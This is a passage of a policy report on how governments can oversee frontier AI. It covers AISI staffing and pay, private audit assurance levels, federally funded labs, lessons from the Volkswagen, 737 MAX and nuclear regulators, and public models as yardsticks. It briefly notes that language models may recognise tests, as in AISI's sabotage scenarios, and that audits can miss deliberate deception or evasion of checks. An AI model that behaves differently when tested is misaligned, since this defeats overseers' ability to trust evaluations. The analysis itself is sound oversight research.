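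There is little direct evidence on how fast such knowledge goes stale, and parts of it probably age at different rates. The habit of reading failed attempts before trusting a score should last for years, but knowledge of a company's data and reward programs may be out of date by its next model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls eightfold in two years, and an engineer who left a company at the start of that period would not have seen any of that work from the inside.

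Two years is a realistic length of service. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a temporary appointment of 24 months for AISI's head of testing. If every engineer came straight from a developer and stayed for two years, with arrivals spread evenly, the average engineer would have left industry one year ago. This turnover would keep the overseer's knowledge fairly current.

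Level 4 research probably slows the ageing but doesn't stop it. People who train small models stay in practice at setting up runs, noticing when they go wrong and finding out why. They learn little from small runs about keeping 100,000 chips working together, but few oversight tasks depend on that.

The more important gap is in knowledge of the methods that companies keep secret. To learn about these, the AI Security Institute relies on its collaborations with developers, which it says give it "privileged access to their development approaches".

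### Recruiting from the companies

AISI pays far less than the companies it tests. According to its red team advert, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top level, a special technical allowance makes up almost half the salary, and the employer's pension contribution adds about £21,600. Around the start of 2026, Anthropic was offering alignment researchers in London £250,000 to £270,000, plus equity. By June the range for the same role was £260,000 to £370,000, according to Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The engineers who know most about building models are the hardest for AISI to afford, because those who develop Anthropic's next models can earn even more. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026) gives a range of £260,000 to £630,000.

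The government has made pay exceptions for senior scientists. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advert for a *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 to £240,000, well above the £100,000 to £162,500 in its *Director AISI* advert.

Closing the pay gap for everyone would be expensive for AISI but much cheaper than frontier training. Paying 100 technical staff an extra £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year, a little under a third of AISI's budget. The cheapest 100,000-chip cluster in Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate would cost more than those raises would over a century.

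Lockwood's doubt that higher pay alone would attract leading experts still stands, but AISI has recruited fairly well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. AISI can offer some things that a developer cannot, such as early access to several rival companies' models and the chance to do research without pressure to ship a product.

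Slow hiring was another obstacle. British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition, while leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI asked for help in 2024. The commission gave it "class approvals", which let it recruit for certain kinds of role outside the normal process, provided that it held technical and behavioural interviews and reported on the appointments. The commission later raised the number of appointments AISI could make and extended the method to other organisations. The arrangement fits the problem well, but it allows only fixed-term appointments, so AISI has to keep finding replacements.

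Many of these people come from the companies AISI tests, and some will probably go back. They may agree with their former colleagues about which risks are serious, and they may still own shares that would lose value if a bad test result delayed a launch. An engineer who hopes to return to industry at three times the pay has a reason to avoid making enemies there. AISI staff have close contacts with the companies at all levels. AISI's red team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and its members may work on joint projects with the first two. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) records the promotion in September of Leung, who used to head OpenAI's governance team.

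None of this shows that AISI has softened a finding, and close contact with developers helps it get faults fixed. But this kind of influence would be hard to detect, because the result might be that AISI never runs a particular test.

A cooling-off period, during which people may not move between a developer and its tester, reduces the risk of capture but makes the tester's knowledge of industry less current. In the two-year example above, a one-year wait before joining would double the average time since an engineer left industry. A wait after leaving the tester would avoid this but make the job less attractive. AISI could also let new arrivals start at once but keep them off their former employer's models. This seems to work better for a large team than for a small one, which might have only one person who understands a particular company's methods.

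### Private auditors under public supervision

If government struggles to employ these experts, private organisations could employ them instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a plan for this. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against set standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

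The paper gives two reasons for leaving most auditing to the private sector. Frontier AI changes quickly and requires deep specialist knowledge, and most governments struggle to build and keep enough expertise. Private auditing also spreads power over oversight among institutions with different incentives and different ways of failing. Governments will already control regulation, enforcement and national security policy, so Brundage and colleagues would rather not give them most of the auditing as well.

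The first reason is right about scale but can be overstated. The paper credits the British and American institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release. Private auditors also need the same scarce engineers. They can hire faster than a ministry and probably pay more, but they still compete with Anthropic's salaries. The second reason depends on there being several independent auditors. If two or three firms did all the work, or one government office could put any auditor out of business, power would be less dispersed than it looked.

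Brundage and colleagues also reject purely private auditing. They want government to accredit or supervise auditors, set minimum requirements for their competence and independence, and punish negligent or misleading audits. They warn that auditing could otherwise become "compliance theater". They propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve the body's standards.

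The paper describes four levels of assurance. The costs are its own loose estimates.

| Assurance level | Length | Cost | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
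| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Level 1 audits were the best available when the paper appeared, and the paper recommends level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. A level 1 audit, the cheapest, can therefore miss the kind of fault that the experienced tester caught in the earlier example. A government that bought level 1 audits to make up for its lack of tacit knowledge would still have that gap.

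The most familiar objection is that companies would choose and pay their own auditors. The paper cites Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would face this problem because there are so few developers. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get a sixth of its income from each, and losing one could force it to dismiss staff.

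The paper recommends safeguards that would help, including disclosure of auditors' financial ties and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends cooling-off periods in both directions, though these would make auditors' knowledge less current, in the same way as AISI's. At assurance level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. A public body could, for instance, collect a levy from all developers and assign the auditors itself. This would remove the company's main hold over its auditor, but the auditor would then depend on the public body for work.

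Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain if auditing became standard, because they evaluate AI models or insure AI risks. That is a reason to check the plan's details, but the paper discusses the failures of auditing in other industries fairly openly.

### Federally funded laboratories

Governments can also fund outside assessors. The United States has long paid universities and non-profit organisations to run research centres for government agencies under long-term agreements. Because their staff are not civil servants, the centres have more freedom over hiring and pay.

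In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed giving these centres a role in the classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. It was mainly concerned that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Department of Defense would choose qualified centres to assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation modelled this division of labour on the government's programme for approving cloud services. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have both worked on AI and cybersecurity.

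These centres' agreements with government restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for funding and avoid the conflict of interest that Enron's auditors had. The proposal calls the added time and cost manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Time could still be a problem, because developers in the scheme give the government up to 30 days with a model before its first release to trusted partners. The centres can do most of the work of checking the standards before a model arrives, but also reviewing the verdict on each model would use up some of the 30 days.

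A centre that is independent of developers may still depend on the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so a centre would be criticising an agency within its own sponsor. The NSA itself sponsors one of the candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The proposal would be stronger if a different department, or Congress, chose the assessor and received its reports. Centres with experience in cybersecurity may also lack experience with frontier models, and they would have to recruit from the same companies as everyone else.

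### What a competent buyer needs

Under both schemes, a public body still has to decide which experts to trust and what to do about their findings. *Position* calls for more experts in government to help set and enforce rules. Contractors can supply evidence for that work, but somebody in government has to know which evidence to ask for.

An agency that has lost much of its expertise may be unable to do this. If contractors do the interesting work, the best staff may leave to join them, and the agency then needs contractors even more. Brundage and colleagues cite an example from aviation, the collapse of oversight at Boeing, where a regulator relied too heavily on the manufacturer's own checks.

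The American testing centre, CAISI, shows how fragile in-house capacity can be. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary, calls for the government to rebuild its expertise. Contractors offer some protection, because a laboratory with a five-year agreement may keep its experts even when the agency's leaders change. But the laboratory's reports will have little effect if nobody in the agency can understand them.

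CAISSI already gets some of its tests from outside. In October, Scale AI, a company known for preparing training data for AI developers, published DualChem, the first set of test questions from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says DualChem should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. To use the results well, CAISSI needs someone who can tell whether a high score means a model could help make a chemical weapon or only that it knows a lot of chemistry.

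A competent buyer also needs to repeat some of its contractors' work. Suppose an auditor runs 20 tests and does four of them badly. If the buyer repeats five of the 20 at random, it has about a 72% chance of including at least one of the bad ones. Repeating tests is level 2 work, and it succeeds only if the buyer's own testers are good enough to notice the fault.

A buyer with level 3 skills can test the auditors. Its staff could fine-tune an open-weight model to hide a dangerous ability, give the model to several competing auditors without saying what is wrong, and see which of them find the ability. An auditor that missed it would have to explain why before getting a contract.

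None of this requires training a frontier model, but it does require more than a few contract managers. A team of 15, with three specialists in each of five areas such as cyberattacks and safeguards, would cost about $5.3 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. That is roughly the cost of five audits at assurance level 2. If CAISSI spent its entire $10 million on ten such audits, it would have no money left for staff to check them.

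Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar role for AISI in Britain. AISI would help set the requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would go beyond AISI's present remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. AISI would also have to keep running some difficult evaluations itself, because testers who only review other people's reports would gradually lose the skills needed to judge them.

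## How regulators of cars, aircraft and reactors check products they do not build

Companies in many industries know more about their products than the officials who check them. Wills names aviation, nuclear power and environmental protection as fields where government supervision is well established despite this. The US regulators of cars, aircraft and reactors do not make the products they check, so their record is indirect evidence on premise 3. The main question is whether they missed serious faults because they lacked experience building such products or for other reasons.

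### Volkswagen and the predictable test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) owns a vehicle laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A manufacturer must show that a new car meets the emission limits, and the EPA repeats some of the manufacturer's tests. The car drives on rollers while equipment collects its exhaust. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), the main test lasts 1,874 seconds, and federal regulations specify how the car must speed up and slow down throughout. Fixed rules make results comparable, but they also mean that manufacturers know exactly what the test will look like.

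Volkswagen equipped its diesel cars with a defeat device, software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected an official test. In normal driving, the software cut the controls back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A car's computer already measures speed, so a program can compare it with the published speed pattern of the test. The program can also check the steering wheel, since one that hardly moves for half an hour suggests the car is on rollers.

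A small university team exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, so it paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars sold in America. In spring 2013 the team put portable instruments in the cars and drove them through Californian cities, along highways and into the hills. A state laboratory also ran the official test on the two Volkswagens among them. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* without naming the cars. Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later identified them.

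| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official test | Nitrogen oxides on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except in the hills (about 10 times) |

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed, so a short road test on a flat highway could have missed the problem.

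A difference between road and laboratory emissions does not prove cheating, as the BMW's result in the hills suggests. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says a three- to fourfold difference over a trip would not be surprising. Regulators still had to find the cause. According to the timeline in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), Volkswagen's engineers admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. The university's award for the project was about $69,000, a fifth of IFP's estimate of the annual cost of one technical employee at the US AI testing centre.

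The EPA gave its inspector general three reasons for missing Volkswagen's fraud. Diesels were a tiny share of cars and did not seem to need special attention, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the law required, and the EPA had relied entirely on the standard tests. None of these reasons is a lack of experience in building engines, and a car built by the EPA would not have contained Volkswagen's software. The agency also had some warning. It had caught Volkswagen with undisclosed devices in 1974, and roadside sensors in Colorado had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagen diesels before the university's study, though nobody noticed those readings until later.

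After 2015, the EPA added "special testing", which uses altered versions of the standard tests, entirely new tests and measurements on the road. The EPA soon used these methods to find an undisclosed device in Fiat Chrysler's diesel Jeeps and trucks. The inspector general judged the new controls effective but found that staffing had not grown with the workload and that special testing had no written procedures. The inspector general also warned that the EPA might drop special testing when money was short.

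### The 737 MAX and the information the FAA lacked

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners in the United States, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. By 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

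The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from the sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited experience and knowledge of key parts of the aircraft. The office had only two technical staff for each Boeing programme. The panel concluded that the staff shortage may have kept too many specialists out of the process.

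The FAA's lack of information was at least as serious a problem. Boeing designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds, but did not update some certification documents to describe the change. It split the description of MCAS across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out important assumptions. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing. The Department of Transportation OIG's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

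Some of the weaknesses were visible in the documents. Boeing had to show that pilots could control the aircraft after three seconds of unwanted tail movement. In its test it used a rate of 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total, but MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 0.8 degrees in total. An engineer who had both numbers could have questioned the test without having designed an aircraft. The panel knew in hindsight which system to examine, but it believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

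*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture as well as misjudgements by Boeing. It also describes how the aircraft's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, so even working for the manufacturer did not guarantee the relevant knowledge.

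The case gives premise 3 some support because the FAA lacked people who understood the design. But the inquiries recommended more experienced specialists, earlier involvement and fuller documents. Hiring alone would also not make the checks independent of Boeing. The panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee later found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the aircraft's recertification.

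### Recalculating a reactor accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. It cannot test each new reactor by breaking a pipe, so it checks many safety claims by simulation. The applicant submits calculations, and NRC staff can repeat them with programs, known as codes, that the agency has developed with outside laboratories. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* describes how it uses these codes.

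Suppose a large pipe breaks and cooling water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay continues to heat the fuel. The simulation divides the reactor into many small parts and advances in short steps of time. In simplified form, it calculates for each part:

Heat capacity × change in temperature = heat produced − heat carried away

US rules require the metal tubes around a reactor's fuel to stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). If the applicant calculates a peak temperature of 1,900°F and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates 1,930°F with its own program, the close agreement supports the applicant's result. If the NRC gets 2,250°F, its staff have to find out which assumption explains the difference. They also vary the uncertain inputs, such as how well the water carries heat away, and focus their review on those that change the result most.

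Several programs contribute to the result. SCALE calculates the heat from radioactive decay, FAST calculates the condition of the fuel, and TRACE calculates the flow of water and heat. If the fuel melts, MELCOR estimates how much radioactive material escapes. The NRC relies on outside help for much of this work. World Nuclear News' *Sandia extends computer modelling code to advanced reactors* reports that Sandia National Laboratories, a federally funded research centre, has been adapting MELCOR to new types of reactor. Foreign partners also test the NRC's programs and report errors.

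This works only because experiments have shown how real materials behave, and some of those experiments needed a reactor. From the late 1970s to the mid-1980s, a US government laboratory in Idaho ran one, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, to study what happens when coolant escapes. It was far smaller than a commercial plant and existed for research, so it is a reasonable parallel to level 4.

Recalculation is weaker where data are scarce. The NRC expects larger uncertainties for new kinds of fuel and is seeking data from the Department of Energy, an industry research institute and the fuel's manufacturers. If the NRC and the company it is checking use the same faulty measurements, their answers can agree and still be wrong. The NRC says its programs have supported decisions successfully for decades, but it gives no count of the mistakes they caught.

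A simulation of the design also cannot reveal damage that nobody has entered into it. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, down to a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had let the plant run past the inspection date the agency first proposed. The regulator needed someone to inspect the lid, and experience building reactors would not have replaced that inspection.

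### What carries over to AI testing

Car and reactor regulators can rely on measurable limits and stable physics. A gram of nitrogen oxides is the same in any laboratory, and the heat equation applies even to an unbuilt reactor. AI overseers have few agreed limits of this kind, and no equation predicts what a model will do from its training data. Even developers have to test a finished model to find out.

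The 737 MAX is a closer parallel because the error concerned how pilots would react to software and a confusing set of alarms, which is harder to predict than well-understood aerodynamics. The FAA's guidance allowed three seconds for a pilot to react, a decades-old figure whose basis the panel could not establish. Pilots often take much longer. Almost everything an AI overseer wants to know is similarly hard to predict.

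The EPA's remedy for test recognition would only partly work for AI. Overseers can keep their tests secret and change them often, which would stop a developer from training a model on the answers. Volkswagen's software looked for a few known patterns, so an altered test could defeat it, but a language model may recognise a test it has never seen, as some did in AISI's sabotage scenarios. It may learn to do this without any engineer intending it, and there is no separate piece of code for an inspector to find.

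For AI, the closest equivalent to measuring cars on the road is to examine records of real use, or to rerun real users' requests through the model. If the model behaves worse in either case than it did in tests, the overseer has a reason to investigate before anyone knows the cause, as regulators did with Volkswagen. But a car emits nitrogen oxides on every kilometre, while a model might do something dangerous in one session out of a million, so an overseer would need to examine about three million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a closed model, the developer holds these records, and they contain users' private conversations.

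The university team could also test Volkswagens without Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can get hold of a car. Outsiders can test an AI model without its developer's permission only if its weights are open.

The FAA's problems with documents apply more directly to AI. If a developer assesses a model and then, before release, gives it new tools or lets it work for longer, the first assessment may no longer apply. An overseer can require one complete description of the system and an update after every important change. Reading these documents is level 1 work, but it requires enough qualified people. The EU AI Office's safety unit is about the size of the FAA's Boeing office, but it oversees several developers instead of one.

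### Recalculation with small models

An overseer can check some AI developers' claims by recalculation, much as nuclear regulators do, without training a model. It can take the transcripts of a developer's tests and grade them again with its own methods. It can also estimate training compute from the number of weights and tokens, then check whether the reported chip hours are plausible.

Checking a claim about a training method is harder. Suppose a developer says its trials at one, three and thirteen billion weights showed that filtering its data keeps dangerous knowledge out of its model. An overseer at level 4 could train models of the same sizes, using the same data and settings but its own software and tests. At the $2 rental price used earlier, one run with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens costs about $28,000. Matching results would give the overseer good evidence that the method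 works at those sizes. If the results differ, the developer has to explain why, as a reactor designer would.

The comparison with reactors is weakest at the last step, from small models to the full one. Nuclear engineers can calculate how heat and water will behave in a larger plant, though they still allow for error. AI researchers have only scaling laws, which are trends fitted to earlier training runs and, like other AI forecasts, are weak at predicting particular abilities. An overseer could repeat every small run perfectly and still be wrong about the large model, so it would have to test that model as well.

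This is a better precedent for level 4 than for level 5. The US government built a small reactor to learn about accidents in general, and the NRC uses that kind of knowledge to question designs it has never built. The NRC would have learned less about a private reactor from a full-sized public one than from a calculation based on the private reactor's own plans.

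## Publicly built models as a yardstick for private developers

Testing a developer's model does not settle claims about what the developer could have done instead. A developer may say, for example, that a safeguard would cost too much, or that nobody can train a good model without using data whose owners object. Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty. They can find out whether a reactor design is safe by repeating the designer's calculations, but not whether another company would have made an equally safe reactor for less.

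A public body could check some of them by building a model of its own. This argument does not need premise 3, since the overseer gains a comparison even if its engineers learn nothing new. Economists call the general idea yardstick competition, which means judging one producer by the costs or results of comparable producers, one of which may be public.

### Shleifer's model

The standard theory comes from Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). It concerns companies that each have a local monopoly, such as water suppliers, and a regulator that sets their prices. If the regulator sets each company's price equal to its costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because its price will fall by the same amount. The regulator would like to base the price on the lowest achievable cost, but only the company knows what that is.

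Shleifer's solution is to base each company's price on what the others spend. If there are N companies, and cⱼ is company j's cost of producing one unit, then company i may charge

pᵢ = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ cⱼ, summed over every company j except i.

This is the average cost of all the other companies. Company i's own cost does not appear in the formula, so the company keeps everything it saves.

Cutting costs usually takes investment. Let R(c) be the investment needed to bring the unit cost down to c, and q(p) the number of units customers buy at price p. Company i's profit is then

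(pᵢ − cᵢ) × q(pᵢ) − R(cᵢ) + Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is a lump sum equal to the other companies' average investment. Nothing company i does changes pᵢ or Tᵢ. If it lowers its unit cost by a penny, it gains a penny on each unit sold, and it will keep investing until the next penny costs more than that. This is also where a government that cared only about the total benefit to companies and customers would want it to stop. Because the companies are identical, they all end up with the same cost. The price equals that cost, the lump sum pays for the investment, and no company makes an excess profit.

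Suppose a regulator lets each of three companies charge the average of the other two companies' costs. All three have a cost of $10 per unit, so each may charge $10. Company A then cuts its cost to $8. Its price stays at $10, because B's and C's costs have not changed, and it earns $2 on each unit. B and C may now charge only $9, the average of $8 and $10, so they lose $1 per unit until they catch up. Once all three have costs of $8, they all charge $8 and customers get the whole benefit.

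The scheme fails if the companies collude. If all three report costs of $14 when the true figure is $10, each is allowed to charge $14 and earns $4 per unit. It can also fail if the companies face different conditions. If C serves a mountainous area and cannot get its costs below $13, it is still allowed to charge only $10 and will go bankrupt, while A and B are allowed to charge $11.50 and earn an extra $1.50 per unit without any extra effort. Shleifer shows that a regulator can correct for differences it can observe, such as terrain, by estimating how much each one adds to costs, but this takes far more than three companies.

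The model also assumes that the regulator sees true costs, that it will let a wasteful company fail, and that all companies' units are equally good. Shleifer notes that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays hospitals in a very similar way, with a price for each type of diagnosis. A hospital can save money by treating patients efficiently or by sending them home too early, and the cost figures alone do not show which it has done.

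The model doesn't require any of the companies to be public, but a public one helps, mainly when the private ones are few and have the same reason to exaggerate their costs. If A and B falsely report $14 while a public company C truthfully reports $10, A may charge only $12. If the regulator uses only C's cost as the standard, A and B may each charge only $10. That standard is reliable only if C is well run and its accounts are complete.

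### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The best-known public yardstick is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. It built dams and sold their electricity through local distributors. According to Neuburger's *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (2024), President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the TVA to be a model for countering the "power trust", the private companies that dominated the industry. State commissions could already limit those companies' rates, but they didn't reliably know what electricity should cost. In 1937, Leverett Lyon of the Brookings Institution attributed the yardstick policy to that lack of knowledge.

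TVA's standard household rate was 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month, 2 cents for the next 150, and less after that. American households at the time paid about 5.5 cents on average and used about 50 kilowatt-hours a month. A household using that much would have paid $1.50 a month at TVA's rate instead of about $2.75.

The private utilities replied that TVA's rates understated the cost of supplying electricity. TVA's dams also controlled floods and made the river navigable, and it could decide how much of their cost to charge to electricity. If a dam cost $40 million and TVA assigned half to floods and navigation, its power customers had to repay only $20 million, whereas a private company had to recover the full cost from its customers. TVA also borrowed more cheaply and did not pay ordinary taxes, and federal grants and loans helped towns build their own distribution networks.

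The complaint was partly right, and it lasted. In the 1990s, the GAO, Congress's auditor, pointed out that investors assumed the government would stand behind TVA's bonds, although it did not guarantee them. This assumption earned TVA the top credit rating, and the Department of Energy estimated that losing that rating would add about $270 million a year to TVA's interest costs, or 5% of its 1994 revenue of $5.4 billion. A yardstick with an error of that size is still accurate enough to detect a price that is double what it should be, but not one that is 3% too high.

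However, cheap generation probably does not fully explain TVA's low retail prices. TVA charged early customers such as the city of Tupelo, Mississippi, a wholesale price comparable with what neighbouring private systems charged one another for guaranteed supply.

It is harder to say whether the yardstick made private companies cut their prices. The economists Carl Kitchens and Taylor Jaworski later compared public and private household prices in more than 15,000 American markets. For typical levels of use, they found a small difference in 1935 and almost none by 1940. Private companies may have lowered their prices because voters could now see a cheaper alternative and might demand a public takeover. But the small gap in 1935 suggests that many private companies were not overcharging by much to begin with, despite what the national average implied. The study covers all kinds of public utilities,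 so it does not test the effect of TVA alone.

Later comparisons of TVA with private utilities disagree. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) calls TVA's record "decidedly mixed" but finds that it does better than its private peers in some ways, with cheaper and cleaner electricity. *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Glozer, 2014), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that TVA's rates were higher than those of all but one of the larger private utilities in the neighbouring states. The two comparisons are a decade apart, and the choice of customers also matters, since the GAO reported in 2002 that the gap between TVA's rates and other utilities' varied by category of customer. People have argued for decades about the relative price of a kilowatt-hour even though it is the same product everywhere, so they will certainly argue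 about the relative cost of an AI safeguard.

TVA also stopped being a yardstick in its own territory, because households there no longer had a local private company to compare it with. Neuburger recounts that TVA displaced the private utilities there and became a monopoly itself. Its board had sole authority over the rates it charged its 160 distributors, and it generally did not have to compete.

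### From electricity prices to AI safeguards

No regulator sets the price of using a frontier model, so Shleifer's formula does not apply directly, but an AI regulator has the same problem of not knowing companies' costs. A regulator deciding whether to require a safeguard, a record of training data or a way for authors to withdraw their work has to know roughly what the requirement would cost. Most of the people who could tell it work for companies that would have to pay, and each company has a reason to give a high figure even if they do not collude.

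In a hypothetical case, three companies tell a regulator that checking every conversation for attempts to make weapons would add 30% to the cost of running their models. A public team adds such a check to its own model, which has 70 billion weights, and finds that it raises the cost by 8%.

The regulator now knows that 30% is not inevitable for every model, but it does not yet know whether the companies exaggerated. The public team may have built a weaker check or left out the salaries of the people who review alarms. Its users may also ask mostly simple questions, while the companies' customers run agents that work for hours and produce far more text per request.

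Companies could find it harder to justify a high figure for monitoring because their models are larger than the public one. The computation needed to run a model scales with its number of weights, so a monitor with 5.6 billion weights that reads every token adds 8% to the computation of a 70-billion-weight model. If a company's model uses 200 billion weights for each token, the same monitor adds less than 3%. A company that quoted 30% would have to explain why it needed a monitor more than ten times as large. One good reason might be that a more capable model can phrase a dangerous answer in ways a small monitor does not recognise.

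The regulator would next run the same attacks against the public safeguard and the companies' safeguards. If the public one stops 60% of them and the companies' stop 95%, the costs aren't directly comparable because the safeguards offer different levels of protection. If they perform about equally, the regulator can ask the companies to break down the 30%, and a company that cannot do so has a weak case against the rule.

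The public team could have run this experiment without pre-training anything, by attaching the monitor to an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. That would have been level 3 work at most. Claims about training data are harder to test, because somebody has to train a model without certain data to find out how good it can be. *Deep Ignorance* did this with small models and found that filtering out dangerous biology was cheap. A regulator could already cite that result to a developer that called such filtering unaffordable, and no state had to build a frontier model to produce it.

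### Public models so far

Switzerland has gone furthest in building a model that could serve as a yardstick for data practices. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, made by the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre. The institutions trained them on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40% of the text in languages other than English. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even if the site had been copied before the request. They also used a training method meant to reduce word-for-word memorisation.

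Apertus is much more open than most open-weight models. Along with the weights, its makers published the training code, the data preparation code, and copies of the model saved during training. An outsider can check how they carried out a data owner's request and, with enough chips, could repeat the work.

The larger Apertus model took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual rule of thumb. That is about twice as many as DeepSeek's V3 and less than a fiftieth of the low estimate for a frontier run in 2026. At $2 per GPU hour, renting the chips for one successful run would cost roughly $10 million, excluding staff and failed attempts. If a company told the EU AI Office that nobody could train a useful model while respecting owners' objections to the use of their data, Apertus would be evidence against that claim. The company could still argue that a frontier model needs the excluded data,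 and Apertus is too far behind the frontier to refute that.

OpenEuroLLM is a larger European effort to build open models for all the EU's official languages. About 20 universities, companies and computing centres began work on it in February 2025, with a budget of €37.4 million over three years, about half of what the UK's AI Security Institute receives in one year. The budget excludes most of the computing, which European public supercomputers provide, so anybody using the project as a yardstick for cost would have to add it back, just as private utilities argued that the TVA's yardstick left out part of the cost of its dams.

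Britain has no close equivalent of Apertus, though two projects are using Isambard-AI. One is UK-LLM, led by a team at University College London. Gen AI Hub's *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* describes the project's aim as freely available models that better reflect the UK's languages and needs. The programme of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard Summit 2026* (2026) lists three main releases since 2023, the latest of which outperforms even large commercial models in Welsh. The team made its Welsh model by continuing to train one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. The Welsh model is therefore a good yardstick for how well a company could serve Welsh speakers if it tried, but it offers little evidence about the cost or feasibility of a different approach to the original training.

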